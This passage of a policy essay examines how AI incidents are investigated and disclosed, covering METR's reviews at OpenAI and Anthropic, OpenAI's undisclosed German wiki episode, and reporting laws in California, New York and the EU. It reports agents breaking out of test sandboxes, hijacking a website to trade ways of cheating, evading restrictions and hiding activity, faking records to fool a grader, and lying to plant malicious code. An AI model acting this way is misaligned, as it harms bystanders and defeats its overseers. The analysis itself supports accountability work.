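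One of METR's footnotes covered events outside the agreed period. Several researchers had told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up various unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days later, reporters revealed one of these boards, which was on someone else's website.

### Root causes and air accidents

METR had asked for much more than it got. On 28 July, the day before its first visit, it published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. Under the proposal, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

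Outside investigators would first establish what the models did, which safeguards were on, and whether the models would have done something worse in slightly different conditions. To find the cause, they would then search the training data for similar behaviour and, if possible, retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also check whether the developer's planned fix dealt with the cause.

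METR thinks a broader investigation could take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower inquiry can provide basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries. It included interviews and transcripts but no access to the prototype, and it did not cover training.

Wildeford's comparison with plane crashes suggests a stronger model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines. It can take charge of wreckage and compel testimony. Its job is to find the cause rather than to punish anyone, and US law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. The board still needs expertise from the airline and the manufacturer, but their engineers take part under its direction, so the companies don't control the investigation.

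An equivalent body for AI would need a rule about preserving evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the record but could not rule it out. The body would also need to choose which cases to investigate. METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in a single report covering four developers in May, and few of those would justify months of work.

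### Broader terms at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information.

The arrangement expanded in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had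 since become more open.

| Term | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first; METR also has office space |
| Events covered | 26 June to 13 July | All four break-ins, with transcripts from other periods |
| Control of publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic can require only narrowly defined cuts, which METR may dispute in public |
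| Main limits | No access to the prototype or to training questions | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |

After an incident, a company that expects a lawsuit may have its lawyers direct the internal investigation. The exclusion of legally privileged material could then prevent METR from seeing some of the most useful evidence about who knew what.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank can't ask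 them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

If the first eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. It may just be taking the time its critics wanted it to have at OpenAI. The main follow-up studies of UK AISI's July test came from the institute itself, which ran the test, and from Anthropic, which built the model responsible for most of the harm.

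### The incident that OpenAI did not disclose

On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki called DseWiki as a message board for part of the spring. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

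Outsiders found the evidence in late August by searching the public internet. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents had exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

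The researchers also noticed visits to the wiki from OpenAI. Reuters reports that employees visited after the episode, but Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after the visits. If the visits came before the activity stopped, they would suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about it while the agents were still active. Nolan's figure of about two months would put that in roughly July.

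Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at such behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish its own framework.

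OpenAI is right that no common standard existed, but two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. A letter from individual members has no legal force, so the company could refuse without penalty.

Five days after the first story, Nolan (2026) reported further cases on sites other than the wiki in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Like OpenAI, Google stayed silent about its models' break-ins, and it confirmed the three cases only after a newspaper had reported them.

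### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 is the main American law on reporting AI incidents now in force. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
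- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

No published account of the 2026 incidents describes an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report, and the law exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers try to get a model to disable its monitor and it does, the developer doesn't have to report it. The exemption is reasonable, because otherwise the developers that tested hardest for deception would have the most to report.

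The exemption covers only deception that a test was designed to produce. A cyber test like ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, so a model that deceived its developer during that test would probably not be exempt. The wording is less clear about a model that escapes during a deception test and continues to deceive its developer from outside. Lawmakers could settle this by ending the exemption when a model leaves the scope of its test.

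New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate defines incidents in almost the same words as California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the Act has the same exemption for evaluations. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

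California and New York both considered broader rules. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* reports that late amendments limited the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control to events that caused death or injury. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an early version of the RAISE Act that covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Either earlier version would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack.

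The EU Code covers more of what happens at test sites. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies both before and after a model's release, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting the facts first and the explanation later makes sense, since Anthropic needed about six weeks to correct its own explanation.

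The table gives estimates of how the Californian and European texts apply to four incidents. No court or regulator has published a ruling on these cases.

| Incident | California's SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into outside systems from Irregular's tests | Probably not reportable: no injury, and no known attempt to deceive Anthropic | Reportable if the breach was serious |
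| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Arguable: agents faked some records, but mainly to fool the scoring program | Almost certainly reportable |
| Agents in UK AISI's test try to plant malicious code | Probably not reportable: they lied to strangers, not to the developer | Unclear, because the attempt failed |
| OpenAI's agents take over the German wiki | Arguable: they discussed how to avoid detection | Unclear, but OpenAI did file a report |

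Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover OpenAI's incidents. A company's lawyers would probably read the laws the same way, although the clause on deception leaves room for argument.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told the regulator promptly or only after reporters had called. Either way, the report did not inform the public or other test sites. California's reports are also confidential. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

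None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the most useful warnings. Its staff knew of no harm to anyone outside when they saw agents leaving each other messages in May, or when they traced the network scan on 27 June. The EU Code covers near misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents, but only as part of the report on a serious incident. Its wording also refers to monitoring after a model is on the market. A test site can therefore keep a near miss private, though METR has published two from 2026, in which outside attackers targeted its systems, apparently without obtaining sensitive information.

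### Regulators and the organisations attacked

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence that an invited reviewer might never see. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

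The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits an inquiry into whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. It is less suited to a badly run test, because the victims were mostly bystanders and a company can run a dangerous test without making a false promise to anyone. The subpoenas could still show what staff knew about the earlier warnings.

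An incident may also lead to a criminal case. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. In the United States, prosecutors may decline a case, and the main federal hacking law requires someone to have gained access intentionally. A developer that believed its sandbox was closed therefore has a good defence, though a weaker one if staff knew that agents were attacking outside systems and let the test go on. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko overstates the danger to companies in the United States when he argues that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint and must bring charges if an offence seems plausible.

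An organisation that suffered a break-in could instead sue for negligence, which does not require anyone to have intended harm. It would need to show that the developer or its contractor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused it a loss. Anthropic's admission that it had relied largely on a single barrier would help such a claim. The loss may be hard to prove, especially for the companies from which a model took only a few credentials. New York's new law gives private parties no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

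Victims can act only if they know what happened. Two organisations attacked during Irregular's tests had not noticed until Anthropic searched its old transcripts and told them. That gave them the information they would need to sue Anthropic.

### Whether disclosure duties make sites safer

The best evidence in favour of disclosure is OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which prompted the searches that exposed the break-ins from Irregular's tests. Without it, the open connection at Irregular might have lasted much longer. The announcement was not purely voluntary, because OpenAI made it after Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in.

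A duty to report what a company finds may discourage it from looking. California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, New York's when it determines that one occurred, and Europe's when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that never reads its old transcripts may therefore never face a deadline for reporting the incidents in them.

Let *q* be the chance that a search finds an incident, and *S* the cost of searching. Finding the incident lets the company repair the fault, which is worth *B*, but reporting it costs *D* in lawsuits and bad publicity. If the company doesn't look, there is a chance *r* that outsiders will expose the incident anyway, at a higher cost *P*. A company that considers only its own interests will search when:

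*q* × (*B* + *rP* − *D*) > *S*

Suppose that the repair is worth $1 million, reporting costs $3 million and exposure by outsiders costs $10 million. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the incident, the amount in brackets is negative, and the company would not search even if searching were free. At 30%, the amount is positive and a cheap search is worthwhile. These invented figures illustrate why a reporting duty works better when outsiders might find the incident first.

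Lawmakers can change several of these quantities. Keeping reports confidential lowers *D*. So does the European Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that will hold in practice. Aviation rules go further and protect many pilots from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Protecting whistleblowers raises *r*, and so does giving outside researchers permission to search. The EU Code mentions not retaliating against staff who report serious risks to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy approach to risk.

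Some evidence suggests that the chilling effect is real. METR's investigators worried about it while editing their report, and Reuters' sources describe resistance inside OpenAI to a wider search. But no American law required OpenAI to disclose what it found, so fear of publicity can discourage a search even without a legal duty. Repealing or weakening disclosure duties would not remove that fear.

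A more direct remedy would require each site to keep its network logs, compare them with the scope of each test, and report any successful connection that the test did not permit, whether or not it caused harm. Nobody would need to decide what a model believed or how much damage it had done. Most reports would describe minor faults, so a regulator could accept them in confidence and send investigators only to the serious cases. At Irregular, this rule would have applied from the first run with an open connection, provided someone compared the logs with what the prompt told the model about internet access.
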